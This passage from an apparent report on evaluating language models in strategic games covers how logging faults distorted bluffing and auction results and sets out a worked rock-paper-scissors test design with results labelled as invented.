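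The first release reported that players holding a 1, 2 or 3 should bluff 34 percent of the time, and that the models converged to within 4 percent of this target. But Pechon-Elkins and Chun had derived the target from payoffs that the game didn't use. With the real payoffs, they found an equilibrium in which players bluff whenever they hold a 1 or 2 and never otherwise. The bluffing rate is two-thirds for numbers from 1 to 3 and one third overall. A third of all claims of 6 are bluffs, so a challenger wins 4 points a third of the time and loses 2 the rest of the time. This averages zero, which makes challenging no better or worse than staying quiet.

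The recorded bluffing rate for low numbers drifted to 34 percent by the last two rounds, mostly because of a software fault. Some models used up their output limit on hidden reasoning and returned nothing. The software recorded each empty reply as a claim of 1, which can never be a bluff. This happened in 1,274 of Kimi K2's 1,280 turns and 1,101 of GPT-5-mini's. Among real replies, the rate moved between 48 and 64 percent and didn't settle near any of the targets.

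In the prisoner's dilemma, the software recorded empty replies as defections, and the first release described Kimi K2's resulting record as "strategic defection timing". In an auction, the software replaced unusable replies with the equilibrium bid. Almost 89 percent of Kimi K2's replies were unusable, so these substitutions made its play look nearly perfect. The failures also distorted the other models' ratings, because those models had gained or lost points against moves that the software had filled in.

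Rock-paper-scissors is especially vulnerable to this fault. If the software replaces failed replies with random moves, a model that never answers will look like a perfect equilibrium player. Shadarevian and colleagues used random legal moves as a fallback in their card games, but reported that these made up at most 0.33 percent of any model's moves. Xie and colleagues gave missing forecasts the maximum penalty in their main training comparisons, so a model couldn't improve its result by failing to answer.

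Even the corrected equilibrium did not explain the models' behaviour well. Pechon-Elkins and Chun fitted a constant bluffing rate to each model, ranging from 11 to 73 percent, and used it to predict held-out choices. These rates predicted the choices at least as well as every equilibrium tested, including versions that allow for mistakes. The equilibrium's overall bluffing rate did as well only for models whose own rate was similar.

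Before claiming that a model responds strategically to its opponent, a researcher should show that the claim predicts new choices better than a constant habit does, which is a harder test than beating random play. Pechon-Elkins and Chun add that testing whether models respond to an opponent would require scripted partners, which their study did not include.

### A worked design

Suppose an evaluator wants to know why models A and B score near zero against each other in rock-paper-scissors, and cares about any bias of 10 percentage points or more. An ideal reader needs about 139 rounds to find a 10-point bias, so a 300-round match leaves about half the rounds to exploit it. Each model plays 20 matches against each of six programs. The table shows how much a player who knew the program's rule could win per match, and the error of a forecast that gives each move a probability of one third.

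| Program | Maximum gain per match | Error of a one-third forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Always plays rock | 300 | 0.667 |
| Beats the player's most frequent move so far | almost 300 | about 0.667 |
| Cycles through the moves, with 10 percent random deviations | 255 | 0.482 |
| Plays scissors 60 percent of the time, the others 20 percent each | 120 | 0.107 |
| Plays rock 43 percent of the time, the others 28 percent each | 45 | 0.015 |
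| Plays uniformly | 0 | 0 |

A single match's score has a standard deviation of about 14 points, so the average of 20 matches has a standard error of about 3.2. A reader who finds the 43 percent bias after 139 rounds gains about 24 points in the rest of the match, which is more than seven standard errors.

For the forecasts, the evaluator shows both models 20 recorded histories from each program, cut off at 24, 150 and 299 rounds. Against the program that plays rock 43 percent of the time, simple counting has an average error of about 0.027 after 24 rounds, which is worse than answering one third for each move. Counting becomes better after about 43 rounds, and its error falls to about 0.004 by round 150. Answering one third is therefore sensible at round 24, but a model that still does so at round 150 is ignoring useful evidence.

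Next, the evaluator measures exploitability. If the nine possible previous rounds come up equally often, each model's 20 matches against the uniform program contain about 660 examples of each, enough to estimate the model's habits after each to within about 2 percentage points. An exploiter built from these habits then plays 20 matches against the model. These matches are new for the same reason that Foster split each set of replies in half.

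Finally, A and B play 20 matches against each other and 20 against copies of themselves. The evaluator uses the A–B matches to build an imitation of each model, then has the other model play 20 matches against that imitation. In all, each model makes about 66,000 moves, and the evaluator reports how many replies failed.

The following results are invented. The reference column shows what a reader who had to find the pattern could achieve.

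| Measurement | Random play | Reference | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score against always rock | 0 | 297 | 296 | 290 |
| Score against 60 percent scissors | 0 | 112 | 104 | 9 |
| Score against 43 percent rock | 0 | 24 | 15 | 1 |
| Forecast error for 43 percent rock, round 150 | 0.015 | 0.004 | 0.008 | 0.015 |
| Points the exploiter wins from the model | 0 | – | 61 | 4 |
| Score against each other | 0 | – | −2 | 2 |
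| Score against the other's imitation | 0 | – | 1 | 3 |

Model A reads opponents fairly well, but B's play had almost no pattern to exploit. The exploiter won only 4 points per match from B, which is within the noise. It won 61 points per match from A, so A's play did have a pattern, but B missed it. B also scored near zero against the imitation of A, so A's adapting doesn't explain why B missed it, as long as the exploiter also beats that imitation. The score between A and B was therefore near zero because B was both unreadable and a poor reader. B would have passed a test that used only the always-rock program.

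The result for B does not rule out an exploiter of this kind winning up to about 10 points per match, or 0.03 per round, which is two standard errors above the estimate. An exploiter that looked further back than the previous round might win more.

### What a quiet match permits anyone to claim

A near-zero average score limits how large an advantage either model could have had. After five matches of 24 rounds, an average of exactly zero is still consistent with one model having an advantage of up to 0.15 points per round. After twenty matches of 300 rounds, that limit falls to about 0.02. These limits apply only to this pair of models, with these prompts and settings.

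Both models may still be vulnerable to other opponents. Small biases are hard to exploit during a match because an opponent sees each situation only a few times. But if a model is publicly available, someone can send it the same invented history thousands of times before a match and measure its biases precisely. The number of rounds then matters much less. A developer should therefore test a model against an exploiter with this kind of access before deploying it against people or companies with something to gain.

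A match in which neither model exploits the other doesn't show that they can't infer an opponent's strategy. A model that ties with its copy may still exploit a weaker model or a predictable person. If developers want to rule out the ability to infer strategies, for instance because they don't want pricing agents to learn how to manipulate each other, they need to test the model against a range of opponents whose strategies can be inferred.

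A developer who sees only steady cooperation learns that the models cooperate while nothing goes wrong, but not how they respond to a defection. In deployment, a defection may be accidental. If software recorded one garbled reply as a defection, a player following the grim strategy that Pal and colleagues found in GPT-4o would never cooperate again.

Changing the prompt can also change the behaviour. When Pechon-Elkins and Chun described the bluffing game in plainer terms with the same payoffs, GPT-4o-mini's bluffing rate for low numbers rose from 8 percent to at least 65 percent, while Claude Haiku's stayed near 59 percent. A developer therefore needs to repeat the tests with the prompt the deployed model will receive.
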